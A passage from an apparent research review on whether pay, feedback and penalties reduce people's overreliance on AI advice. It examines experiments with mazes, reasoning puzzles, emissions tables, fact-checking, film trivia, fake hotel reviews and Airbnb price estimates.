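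It is unclear how far the result extends beyond mazes. Before using mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two studies with similar hypotheses in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both early because the effects did not look large, and they do not report the figures. Those studies varied the length of the text and whether explanations were present, but not pay. They think the longer passages were too easy to skim, so the studies did not vary effort enough. They may be right, but they still chose the maze task after another task had failed to produce the expected pattern.

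### A bonus combined with feedback

Shaw and Nave found a much larger change in behaviour in the third experiment of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a January 2026 preprint. The 450 online participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. On six of them, they could consult a chatbot with hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. On the remaining puzzle, placed at random in the sequence, they had no chatbot.

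For each correct answer, 238 of the participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery. They also saw immediately after each puzzle whether they had answered correctly. The other 212 received no bonus and no feedback.

| Measure | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% | +4.6 |
| Wrong advice overridden, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% | +22.3 |
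| Accuracy on puzzles with right advice available | 68.5% | 81.0% | +12.5 |
| Accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice available | 30.7% | 45.5% | +14.8 |
| Accuracy on the puzzle without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% | +21.8 |

The override rates are good evidence that participants became better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Without a bonus or feedback, people who consulted the chatbot overrode 20.0% of its wrong answers and 12.4% of its right ones, a difference that Shaw and Nave could not distinguish from chance. With both, people who consulted it overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers and 7.8% of the right ones. If they had become generally more suspicious of the chatbot, they would have rejected more of its right answers too. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers they received.

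However, accuracy without the chatbot rose by about 22 points (bottom row of the table), so the bonus and feedback made people much better at the puzzles. People who can solve a puzzle will often notice that the chatbot's answer is wrong, even if their attitude to chatbots hasn't changed. This may explain much of the rise in overrides.

Participants who consulted the chatbot once or never provide further evidence of a general improvement. Their accuracy with the chatbot available rose from 44.7% to 64.6%, and better handling of advice cannot explain much of that gain because they took almost no advice. Among those who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice rose from 26.8% to 40.6%. Shaw and Nave grouped participants by what they did during the experiment, so the bonus and feedback may have changed who ended up in each group. But the first group's improvement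 is as large as the one on the puzzle without a chatbot.

The unaided puzzle can also be used to measure how much accuracy people lost when wrong advice was available. Without a bonus or feedback, they answered 42.4% correctly alone and 30.7% with wrong advice on offer, a loss of about 12 points. With both a bonus and feedback, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 45.5%, a loss of about 19 points. Each person answered only one puzzle alone, so these figures are imprecise and the increase from 12 to 19 could be due to chance. But there is no sign that the bonus and feedback reduced the loss.

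People could override wrong advice twice as often and still lose so much accuracy to it partly because better solvers have more correct answers to lose. Accepting the chatbot's wrong answer lowers a participant's accuracy only if she would otherwise have solved the puzzle, which the bonus and feedback may have enabled her to do. Accuracy also covers the puzzles on which people did not consult the chatbot, which the override rate leaves out.

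### What the feedback may have done

Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback to the same people, so their experiment cannot show how much each contributed. This matters because feedback not only reinforces the motivation to be accurate but also gives people information that can change what they believe about the chatbot.

About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. A participant who copies one of these and then sees that it is incorrect has direct evidence that the chatbot makes mistakes. In the checking model, suppose that checking an answer has an effort cost of 5 cents and an 80% chance of catching an error. If a participant expects one wrong answer in fifty, her break-even stake is $3.13, so the 20-cent bonus has no effect on her. If feedback convinces her that half the answers are wrong, her break-even stake falls to 12.5 cents, and the bonus is enough to make her check.

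In this example, the bonus alone would have been too small to make someone who trusted the chatbot check its advice, and feedback alone would have given her no financial reason to check. Combining the two could therefore have a large effect even if neither has any effect alone.

Feedback also gives people who fall for the tempting answer a reason to check their next answer more carefully, whether or not a chatbot is available. This could account for much of the 22-point gain in unaided accuracy, which is large for a bonus alone. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports a 3% increase in accuracy among data labelers with an accuracy bonus. Marcoccia and colleagues, whose payments included a deduction for errors, found that the stakes had no meaningful effect on the accuracy of people without AI advice. These tasks differ from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where rechecking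 an answer often reveals the mistake, so the comparison only suggests that feedback produced much of the gain.

Shaw and Nave included feedback partly to test their own theory. They reasoned that if people defer to the chatbot because they think it is accurate, seeing its errors should weaken their deference. Deference did weaken, and they stress that it did not disappear. But each participant received only about three wrong answers from the chatbot in the session, and the averages include the early puzzles, when people had seen little or no feedback. Someone with years of good experience with chatbots could reasonably need more evidence than that to change her mind.

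The confidence ratings are hard to interpret for the same reason. Participants rated their confidence in each answer before they saw whether it was correct. Under the effort-based explanation, people who begin to check should become more confident, but confidence did not rise among those with the bonus and feedback, and the estimate was slightly negative. Feedback could have cancelled out any increase by reminding people how often they had been wrong.

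An experiment with four groups would separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of feedback: one group would receive neither, one only the bonus, one only feedback, and one both. Comparing the groups on just the first puzzle would also come closer to isolating the effect of pay, because nobody had yet received feedback when answering it. None of the three experiments in the preprint has these four groups, and an account of the research published in May by Wharton Executive Education (2026) still describes three experiments.

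### A prize for the most accurate annotators

The largest experiment on a pure accuracy bonus found no benefit from it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as the company's "Scope 3" emissions for 2020. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's supply chain, except those from purchased electricity.) Participants had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the suggested values themselves to control the errors.

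Each annotator checked ten tables. The analysis covers the last seven, four of which had a wrong suggestion. Everyone earned £1.95. Just before the annotators began, the researchers told half of them that the most accurate 10% would receive another £0.75.

This offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on the share of wrong suggestions that annotators accepted. Those who could win the prize made slightly more corrections, including unnecessary ones, but Beck and colleagues judged the difference too small to matter. A statistical model that accounted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent gave the same result.

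With this many participants, the absence of an effect is informative. In another part of the same experiment, half the annotators had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference was statistically significant. The prize also divided the annotators about equally, so a two-point improvement from it would probably have been detected.

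The experiment rules out a benefit only from this particular prize, which was worth very little. A one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75 is worth 7.5 pence on average, or less than a penny per table. The average annotator spent 48 seconds on each of the later tables. Few people would work noticeably harder on such a table for less than a penny, so the effort-based explanation also predicts almost no effect. In a tournament, someone who doubts she can reach the top tenth has even less to gain from trying.

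Beck and colleagues suggest that the small amount and the low chance of winning may explain the result. They also suggest that the annotators were already doing their best and that the task was hard. They note that some people wrote to say how much the work interested them, and that annotators often took longer over a screen than the researchers expected.

The types of error that annotators missed give some support to the idea that difficulty limited their performance. They caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had supposedly misread the digits and about 77% of those in which it had taken a value for the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. A person who doesn't understand the rules may study the table for longer and still accept the wrong value. However, annotators also missed about a fifth of the other errors. They could have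 caught many of those with more care, but the prize did not lead them to do so.

Requiring annotators to type in a correct value when they rejected a suggestion had a clearer effect on their behaviour than the prize. Annotators who had to do this rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct values. They had to do the typing at every rejection, even though it took only a few seconds and seems minor next to reading the table, whereas the prize was uncertain and came only at the end. This result shows that people avoid the effort of rejecting advice, but not whether they also avoided the effort of checking it.

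### Double pay for accurate fact-checkers

Much larger bonuses can also fail. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, paid people on Prolific by the hour to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The raters could search the web. In the bonus version, they earned a second hour's pay if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right.

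The bonus was a considerable incentive. Suppose a rater judges 14 sentences in an hour, about the average without the bonus. She needs 12 correct ratings to reach 80%. If she has a 67% chance of rating each sentence correctly, she will reach that threshold about 11% of the time. If more careful work raises her accuracy to 75%, she will reach it about 28% of the time, so the extra care is worth about a sixth of her hourly pay.

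One group of raters worked without help. Another saw an AI fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict on the sentence. A third saw only its search results and selected quotations. Jain and colleagues ran each version with and without the bonus, using different raters each time. Their results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. Only 60.5% of its verdicts on these sentences were right.

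The bonus did not significantly change overall accuracy in any version. Without help, accuracy was 67.3% for raters with no bonus and 68.9% for raters with one. With search results and quotations, it was 73.3% with no bonus and 72.4% with one.

Jain and colleagues measured overreliance by comparing raters who saw the fact-checker's output with raters who worked alone, on sentences the fact-checker got wrong. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than unaided raters, both with and without the bonus. Compared with those of unaided raters, their odds of being right were a little under half without the bonus and about a third with it.

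The gap looks wider with the bonus partly because unaided raters improved on these sentences, from 61.4% to 67.1%. In the puzzle experiment, people working alone also did better when they had a reason to be accurate, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy by at least as much as it did without that reason. Someone who looked only at people without AI advice would have concluded in both cases that the incentive worked.

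The bonus seems to have made raters work more slowly. Jain and colleagues report that it added about the same amount of time per sentence whichever version of the fact-checker people saw. Raters who saw a wrong verdict therefore appear to have put in extra effort and still agreed with it. If so, unwillingness to spend time cannot fully explain why they accepted wrong verdicts.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the emissions tables. The groups in the main fact-checking experiments averaged only 72 raters. The researchers ran the assisted versions with the bonus a week after the ones without it, so something other than pay could have differed between them. The improvement among unaided raters could easily be due to chance, because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons.

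The way the fact-checker presented its findings had a clearer effect than the bonus. Raters who saw only search results and quotations did no worse than unaided raters on the sentences the fact-checker had got wrong, whether or not they could earn a bonus. In the maze experiment, highlighting a route seems to have had more effect than a fiftyfold increase in pay. Both displays gave people something they could examine for themselves, although only the highlighted route came with the AI's answer.

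Jain and colleagues contrast their result with that of Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that overreliance fell. The difference between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. A person who traces a wrong route through a maze eventually reaches a wall, but a person who checks a factual claim may read several web pages without finding anything decisive, while the AI's plausible-sounding reasoning stays on the screen. A bonus can persuade people to spend more time on either task, but the extra time is much more likely to expose the AI's error in the maze task.

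## What happens when wrong answers cost money?

In the maze, emissions and fact-checking experiments, a wrong answer cost participants only the bonus they missed. A penalty makes a wrong answer worse than no answer, so people who can decline to answer have a reason to admit they don't know. Marcoccia and colleagues tested such a penalty on 2,508 people in three experiments (their Studies 2, 3 and 4). People who could see an AI's advice gave fewer wrong answers when mistakes cost money, but more than three-quarters of their answers were still wrong.

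### Ten cents either way

Everyone answered the same six questions about films, such as which animal decorates the bow of the pirates' ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, with or without AI advice and with or without money at stake. Participants with money at stake gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The others received only the base fee of £0.30.

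The advice consisted of 18 stored answers, three for each question, which a language model called Step 3.5 Flash had produced in an earlier experiment. In Studies 2 and 3, participants could click to see one of the three answers to a question, chosen at random. In Study 4, the answer appeared automatically.

Each cell in the table gives the result without stakes, followed by the result with stakes.

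| | Study 2 (812 people) | Study 3 (843 people) | Study 4 (853 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Correct, without AI | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |
| Declined, with AI | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| Declined, without AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |
| Wrong, with AI | 89% → 81% | 88% → 76% | 92% → 79% |
| Wrong, without AI | 55% → 46% | 41% → 32% | 38% → 34% |
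| Requests for advice, out of six | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | Advice always shown |

The figures in the wrong-answer rows come from subtracting the correct and declined answers from the total. They somewhat overstate overreliance, because some people with AI advice made mistakes that did not come from the advice. Marcoccia and colleagues do not report how often answers matched the advice.

Without stakes, people with the AI did hardly better than if they had copied it every time. Of the AI's 18 stored answers, one is clearly acceptable under the researchers' scoring rules (the turtle in *Momo* is green). Another is arguably acceptable, because it describes the uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* as white with blue trim, and the researchers accepted "white". Someone who always copied the AI would have scored 6% or 11% on average, depending on whether the researchers counted the uniform answer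 as correct. The groups with AI and no stakes scored between 7% and 11%.

People without the AI got more than a quarter of the questions right. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, those with the AI could presumably have done about as well on their own. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the advice led people to get some questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

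### Did the penalty change how people treated the advice?

Stakes raised the accuracy of people with the AI by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three experiments. In Study 2, they also raised the accuracy of people without it by about 6 points. Having the AI available lowered accuracy by 18 points without stakes and 16 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). Similarly, people without the chatbot also improved in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment.

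Studies 3 and 4 give better evidence that the penalty changed how people used the advice. Stakes had no effect on people without the AI, but the accuracy lost to the AI fell from 17 to 11 points in Study 3 and from 20 to 13 in Study 4. Both reductions were statistically significant (p = 0.026 and p = 0.011). Marcoccia and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, so either result alone would call for caution, but Study 4 found nearly the same reduction as Study 3 with new participants.

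The penalty could have raised accuracy by making people ask for advice less often. In Study 2, the drop in requests equalled about 8% of all questions, with six questions per person. If people answered those questions as well as people without the AI did, overall accuracy would have risen by about 2 points, but it rose by 7. Fewer requests could explain the whole gain only if people knew the answer to nearly every question on which they stopped asking. They may have, since people are most likely to skip advice when they already know the answer. But accuracy rose just as much in Study 4, where everyone saw the advice. At least in that experiment, people must have rejected more of the advice they saw.

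They may have done so by looking up the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not record whether participants searched the internet or asked another AI model. Someone who distrusted the displayed answer and asked ChatGPT instead would count in these results as relying less on AI.

### Saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues mainly studied suspension of judgment, which they measured as the share of questions a person declined. In two earlier experiments without stakes, people without the AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6% and 3%.

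The preregistered prediction for Studies 2 to 4 was that stakes would make people decline more often, but less so if they had the AI. None of the three experiments found a statistically significant interaction, meaning a difference in the effect of stakes between people with and without the AI. The effect was 3.4 points smaller with the AI in Study 2, 2.8 points smaller in Study 3 and 1.2 points larger in Study 4, all well within the range of chance (p = 0.31, 0.51 and 0.78).

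Marcoccia and colleagues take this to mean that the AI and the stakes acted largely independently. That conclusion depends on measuring the effects in percentage points. In Study 3, stakes raised the share of declined questions by similar amounts, 9 points without the AI and 6 points with it. But people with the AI had started at only 1.7%, so their odds of declining became almost five times as high, compared with about one and a half times as high for people without it. Study 4 shows the same pattern. Measured by odds, stakes had more effect on people with the AI, which is the opposite of the prediction. By either measure, people with the AI still declined far less often than people without it.

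Stakes may have had so little effect on declining in Study 2 because participants read the payment rule only once, before the task, and could have forgotten it. In Study 3, the researchers repeated the rule on every question. Stakes then raised the share of declined questions from 2% to 8% among people with the AI, compared with a rise from 1.4% to 1.8% in Study 2.

In Study 3, Marcoccia and colleagues also dropped the confidence ratings that participants had given after each question in Study 2, suspecting that the ratings encouraged guessing. They were probably right, because among people with neither stakes nor AI, who saw no reminders in either experiment, the share of declined questions rose from 17% in Study 2 to 32% in Study 3. Removing the ratings may therefore have contributed to the stronger effect of stakes as well. An experiment that changed only the reminders would show how much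 of the difference they caused.

### When is declining the better bet?

The payment rule makes it possible to work out when someone should decline. Let *p* be the chance that her answer is correct, as she sees it. If she answers, she expects to gain

$0.10 × p − $0.10 × (1 − p) = $0.20 × p − $0.10

If she declines, she gets nothing. Answering is therefore the better bet whenever *p* is above 50%.

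In the model of Holstein and colleagues, only the sum of the reward and the penalty mattered, because people risked the same penalty whether they accepted the advice or solved the case themselves. Someone who declines to answer avoids the penalty, so the relative size of the reward and the penalty matters too. Answering breaks even when the chance of being right equals the penalty divided by the sum of the two.

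In Study 2, people who had both the AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. If that rating is read as a percentage chance of being right, they expected to gain an average of 4.7 cents per answer. But only about 18% of their answers were correct, so they lost an average of about 6.5 cents per answer. Answering was the right choice given what they believed, but they lost money because they overestimated their chances of being right.

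The next table shows how the calculation changes with the penalty if the reward stays at $0.10.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected gain at 73.5% confidence | Average result at the real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 7.4 cents | 1.8 cents |
| $0.10 | 50% | 4.7 cents | −6.5 cents |
| $0.20 | 67% | 2.1 cents | −14.7 cents |
| $0.30 | 75% | −0.6 cents | −23.0 cents |

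The penalty would have had to be about 30 cents to give the average participant with the AI a reason to decline. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether larger stakes would have made people decline more often. Raising the reward and the penalty together would not change the break-even point, which is 50% whether both are ten cents or ten dollars. Larger equal stakes could still make people decline more often if they led people to check the advice and discover that it was wrong.

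Loss aversion would raise the confidence a person needs before answering. If losing ten cents felt twice as bad as gaining ten cents felt good, the break-even point would be 67%, which is still below the average confidence of people with the AI.

Some participants with the AI must have felt less than 50% sure of some answers, and the published average does not show how many of those answers they gave anyway. The confidence ratings may also have been imprecise, since the payment rule did not reward people for reporting their confidence accurately.

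With stakes, people without the AI answered 79% of the questions, even though their average confidence was 37.7, which is below the break-even point. They may still have been following the incentive, because the average may include ratings for questions they declined. If they rated those at zero, their average confidence on the questions they answered was about 48, close to the break-even point.

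Leaving a field blank takes less work than reading the AI's answer and typing it in, so people who copied wrong advice were not taking the easiest option.

### Was it sensible to trust this AI?

Marcoccia and colleagues deny that deferring to an AI that is usually wrong can be sensible delegation. The break-even calculation shows that deferring could still have been sensible given what participants believed, but not whether they had good reason for those beliefs.

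The paper's supplement suggests that many did. The researchers put the same six questions to three leading AI models in July 2026. All three failed the question about Monica's vehicle, but ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave answers to the other five that matched the researchers' list of acceptable ones. Someone who copied either of those two models on every question would have gained 40 cents, while someone who declined every question would have gained nothing. The researchers never told participants which model they were using. A person who assumed that it was as good as the assistants she knew could have expected it to be right more than 74% of the time.

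Participants had some evidence against the AI. One of its stored answers was that Monica Bellucci plays Monica in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, which anyone who had seen the film would know is wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that people normally become less confident and more willing to decline when advice contradicts what they already think. But in Study 2, people with the AI hardly ever declined and were much more confident than people without it.

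That argument is strongest for people who knew an answer and gave it up. But someone who is 60% sure that the uniform is red, and who thinks the AI is right about such questions 75% of the time, does best to switch to the AI's answer if she has no time to check. A sensible person could therefore give up a correct answer here too. To find out which participants made a mistake given their own beliefs, the experimenters would have needed to ask for a first answer, a confidence rating and an estimate of the AI's accuracy before showing the advice.

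The incentive also had a possible loophole. In Study 2, people with the AI averaged about 17% correct and 81% wrong when there were stakes, so under the payment rule they would have lost about 38 cents on average over six questions, roughly the entire base fee. The article gives the rule for each answer but not what happened to someone with a negative total. If participants expected the researchers to treat it as zero, they had much less to lose from a wrong answer, and anyone already behind would have had good reason to keep guessing.

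### Losing part of a promised bonus

In 2024, Haduong and Smith tested penalties on a hotel review task in which people could not decline. One group received flat pay. People in the other group lost $0.80 of their bonus for each error on half of the reviews and $0.10 for each error on the other half. They recruited 161 people and analysed the results of 85.

When errors cost $0.80, participants whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice more often than those with flat pay. But participants whose first answer was right resisted wrong advice no better than the flat-pay group when errors cost $0.80, and less well when errors cost $0.10. Accuracy stayed at 48% to 49% whatever the pay, about the same as guessing between the two possible answers.

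The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that people use AI advice more appropriately when the stakes are high and discount wrong advice more often than when the stakes are lower. The second part is true if we compare $0.80 per error with $0.10. But people resisted wrong advice no better at $0.80 than with flat pay, so the difference arose because they did worse at $0.10. For an employer who currently pays a flat rate, the experiment suggests that a large penalty doesn't help people resist wrong advice and that a small one may do harm.

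It is hard to see why losing 10 cents should make people worse at resisting wrong advice. As in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment, the same people worked at both rates, so they may have saved their effort for the reviews where a wrong answer cost more. The result may also be due to chance, because the analysis covers only 85 people and the measure uses only reviews where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. Haduong and Smith also excluded nearly half of their recruits. If the exclusions removed more careless people from one pay group than the other, the groups would no longer be comparable.

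The payment rule may have weakened the incentive. Each error took $0.80 from the $2 bonus, so three errors used it up. A person with 49% accuracy makes about four errors in the eight reviews and, if the errors are independent, has only about a 13% chance of keeping any of the bonus. The table shows the average bonus remaining at different levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy | $2 bonus, $0.80 lost per error | $1 bonus, $0.10 lost per error |
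|---|---|---|
| 49% | $0.08 | $0.59 |
| 59% | $0.21 | $0.67 |
| 80% | $0.86 | $0.84 |
| 90% | $1.38 | $0.92 |

For someone who is right 49% of the time, ten more points of accuracy are worth about 13 cents under the large penalty and 8 cents under the small one, so making the penalty per error eight times as large less than doubles the reward for doing better. For someone who is right 80% of the time, the same improvement is worth 52 cents under the large penalty and 8 cents under the small one. So the high stakes were much higher than the low stakes only for participants who thought they were good at spotting fake reviews. Many may have thought so, since people seldom know how badly they do at this task. Still, the experiment would have been a clearer test if the bonus had been large enough to cover eight errors.

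Haduong and Smith chose deductions because of loss aversion, but their experiment cannot show whether the framing mattered. They compared a shrinking bonus with flat pay, so the groups differed both in how the researchers described the money and in whether accuracy affected it. A test of framing would give two groups the same payments for the same answers, but describe them as rewards to one group and as deductions to the other. Marcoccia and colleagues did not make this comparison either, because they gave participants both a reward and a penalty or neither.

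### More time on the task, but no better resistance

In 2025, Haduong and Smith extended the work, keeping the review task and the penalties and adding a condition in which participants had 30 seconds for each decision. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw either the words in the review that had influenced it, highlighted by a method called LIME, or a short explanation written by ChatGPT. The next table shows how the payment condition changed people's use of advice, compared with the same display and no added pressure.

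| Display | Switching to correct advice | Holding firm against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Little change | Worse |
| Highlighted words | Better | No change |
| ChatGPT's explanation | Worse | Worse |

The payment condition did not improve resistance to wrong advice with any of the three displays. Without it, people who saw highlighted words switched to correct advice less often than people who saw the verdict alone. The penalties increased switching with highlighted words only enough to make up for this difference. Haduong and Smith call the effects of payment subtle and report no consistent benefit.

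When money was at stake, participants spent 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy barely changed. Most of the extra time came before they saw the advice, so it could improve their use of the advice only by giving them a better first answer to defend.

Participants had few useful clues. In a survey afterwards, 24 mentioned checking grammar, spelling or punctuation, and 23 looked at how specific the review was. Eight looked for human emotion, as if deceptive reviews were written by a machine. Several admitted to guessing. If people look for the wrong signs, extra effort is unlikely to expose an error, and a larger penalty only makes them spend longer looking.

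Ten participants wrote that they came to rely on the AI after its first few verdicts agreed with their own. For people who are right about half the time, such agreement is weak evidence that the AI is accurate, because two people with the same poor method would also agree often.

The time limit had a clearer effect than the payments, and it was harmful. People took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, although they were allowed 30, and both their use of advice and their accuracy got worse. One participant said they simply went along with the AI in the timed part. In the paper's regression, pressure reduced resistance to wrong advice, and this result is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the regression uses a single pressure variable for both the payments and the time limit, so it does not show the effect of the payments alone.

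Haduong's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, includes this work and is more cautious than the 2024 abstract. Haduong writes that pressure can both improve and worsen the use of advice, and describes its effect as "predominantly negative" in the title of one chart. These statements also cover the time limit.

In *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?* (Johnson, 2025), participants with high stakes also took longer to decide without becoming more critical of the AI, and they showed significantly less healthy distrust of it. Johnson raised the stakes with a story as well as with money, and the story may have caused this as easily as the money, so the study is weak evidence about penalties.

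### A trial with three penalties

None of these experiments varied the size of the penalty while keeping the reward constant, but a trial at Clemson University does. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) is a registered plan to recruit 400 people on Prolific and have them count objects in pictures. Each correct count earns $0.25, and each wrong one costs $0.125, $0.25 or $0.375, depending on the group. As of early October 2026, the registry listed the trial as ongoing, with data collection due to end on October 7, and gave no results.

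Participants do three rounds of 30 pictures, with a time limit on each, and can use an AI's recommendations in one of the first two rounds. One button shows the recommendation and another enters it as their answer, so the researchers can distinguish people who look at the advice from people who adopt it, whereas Marcoccia and colleagues counted only requests for advice.

The researchers chose an accuracy of two-thirds for the AI so that following its advice would be profitable at every penalty. Someone who copies every recommendation gains an average of 12.5 cents per picture at the smallest penalty, 8.3 cents at the middle one and 4.2 cents at the largest. The penalties therefore give someone who knows the AI's accuracy no reason to leave a picture blank instead of copying the AI.

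Penalties for wrong answers may give a person a reason to count for herself. Suppose she would be right 80% of the time on her own, and counting has an effort cost of 5 cents. According to the accept-or-solve rule, she is indifferent at the smallest penalty, where the reward and penalty add up to 37.5 cents, and counts for herself at the other two. But the lowest accuracy she would accept from the AI rises only from 67% at the smallest penalty to 72% at the largest, so a larger penalty would change the behaviour only of people who are already close to indifferent.

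The trial may also be too small to detect such changes. Chupak and colleagues calculate that, with all 400 participants, they can detect a difference of 1.9 percentage points between a person's accuracy with and without the AI. But each penalty group has only about 133 people. Assuming the same amount of variation, the AI's effect would have to differ by nearly 5 points between two groups for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Every group also faces a penalty, so the trial can compare larger penalties with smaller ones but not with no penalty.

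The researchers' main predictions concern how many pictures people attempt and how much they would pay for the AI. Before the third round, each participant states the most she would pay for its help. The computer then draws a price between $0.05 and $1.05, and she buys access at that price if her limit is at least as high. Stating her true limit is her best strategy, because her answer affects whether she buys but not what she pays. Chupak and colleagues expect people to offer more when the penalty is larger, which makes sense if the AI helps them. An improvement of five points over 30 pictures would be worth about 56 cents at the smallest penalty and 94 cents at the largest. But a larger penalty should make the advice less attractive to someone who counts better without the AI.

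Participants in the trial also estimate how accurate the AI is, and they earn more for better estimates. The researchers can therefore repeat the break-even calculation for each participant using that person's own beliefs, whereas the film experiments allow the calculation only for a group's average confidence.

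## Can pay for performance make people follow an algorithm more?

People can also lose money by following an algorithm too little. Some simple formulas are right more often than the people who use them, so overriding them usually makes decisions worse. Two studies from 1986 and 1990 found that paying people for good decisions reduced the benefit they got from such formulas. But a much larger experiment, published in January 2026, found that pay made people rely more on an algorithm's advice. When an algorithm is more accurate than its users, relying on it more improves their average accuracy, but they may also accept more of its mistakes.

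### Trying to beat a rule

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, studied when people use a decision rule (a fixed procedure for turning the facts of a case into an answer) in a task where even a good rule is sometimes wrong. Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, studied decision aids in accounting and three kinds of pressure on their users: pay, performance feedback, and having to justify their decisions.

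Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, in *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, describe both studies as finding a paradox in which pay undermined the potential benefits of the rule or aid, apparently because it encouraged people to put unproductive effort into their own judgments instead of relying on the algorithm.

A made-up example shows how trying harder can lower accuracy. Suppose a formula sorts cases into two categories and gets 70 out of 100 right. A person who always follows it also gets 70 right, but if she earns a bonus for each correct answer, she may try to find the 30 cases in which it is wrong. Suppose she overrides it 30 times. She has some skill, so the formula is wrong in 12 of those cases, compared with the 9 expected if she had picked at random. She gains 12 correct answers but loses 18, and finishes with 64.

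To break even, she would need to pick cases so that the formula is wrong in at least half of them, which is hard when it is wrong in only 30% of cases overall.

But her overreliance has fallen from 100% to 60%, because she now follows the formula in only 18 of the 30 cases where it is wrong.

Following the formula takes almost no effort. A person on flat pay has no financial reason to do more, so she follows it and gets a better result than she could by trying to improve on it. Performance pay gives her a reason to try harder, which can paradoxically make her results worse. Samuels and Whitecotton examined this paradox in terms of effort in *An effort based analysis of the paradoxical effects of incentives on decision-aided performance* (2011). But extra effort does harm here only if she also believes she can beat the formula, since higher stakes push people towards whichever option they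 think is more accurate.

### Pricing apartments in Vienna

*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), the final version of Greiner and colleagues' work, reports an experiment in which 1,489 people, with an average age of about 25, estimated the nightly prices of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. For each apartment, they saw a photo, a description, review scores and a map.

Greiner and colleagues combined three kinds of pay with three advice conditions. Some participants received flat pay, some earned more if their own estimates were accurate, and some competed in a tournament. About a third of each pay group worked without advice. The rest made a first estimate, saw an algorithm's estimate and then gave a final one.

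The advice came from a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used facts such as an apartment's number of bedrooms, district and average review score. Half of the participants who received advice read that it came from this AI model, and the other half read that it also incorporated the judgment of five people with experience pricing Airbnb apartments.

The next table shows how much higher the weight of advice (on a scale from 0 to 1) was for other participants than for those with flat pay and the plain AI description.

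| Pay and description | First apartment | Apartments 2 to 5 | Apartments 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay, AI and experts | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Performance pay, AI only | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Performance pay, AI and experts | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Tournament, AI only | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Tournament, AI and experts | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.07 |

Performance pay increased reliance on the algorithm throughout, but the effect is modest. If the algorithm's figure is $30 above a person's first estimate, an extra weight of 0.09 on that figure moves her final estimate another $2.70 toward it.

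Mentioning the experts also increased reliance among people with flat pay, but it made little difference among people with performance pay, who already used the advice more. In a follow-up survey of 1,516 people, respondents rated the credibility of the advice at about 6 out of 10 whether the experts adjusted the model's prediction, the model adjusted the experts' prediction, or the two were averaged.

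### When only the best earn a prize

Unlike ordinary performance pay, a tournament gives people a reason to reject good advice. Suppose ten people compete for one prize, and nine of them copy a formula that is right 70% of the time on two-option cases. If the tenth person copies it too, all ten tie, and she has a 10% chance of winning a random draw for the prize. If she overrides the formula on one case, she wins outright when the formula is wrong on that case, which happens 30% of the time. Overriding therefore triples her chance of winning the prize, even though it makes her answer on that case more likely to be wrong.

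In this example, she judges both the formula and her own ability correctly. An employer who uses a tournament to encourage accuracy may get more overrides simply because people need to differ from their rivals to win.

This did not happen in the apartment experiment. People in the tournament relied on the advice more than people with flat pay did, although on the first apartment the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The incentive to differ may have had little effect because people in this task can avoid a tie without rejecting the advice. They start from different first estimates, so two people who both give the advice a lot of weight will seldom submit exactly the same price.

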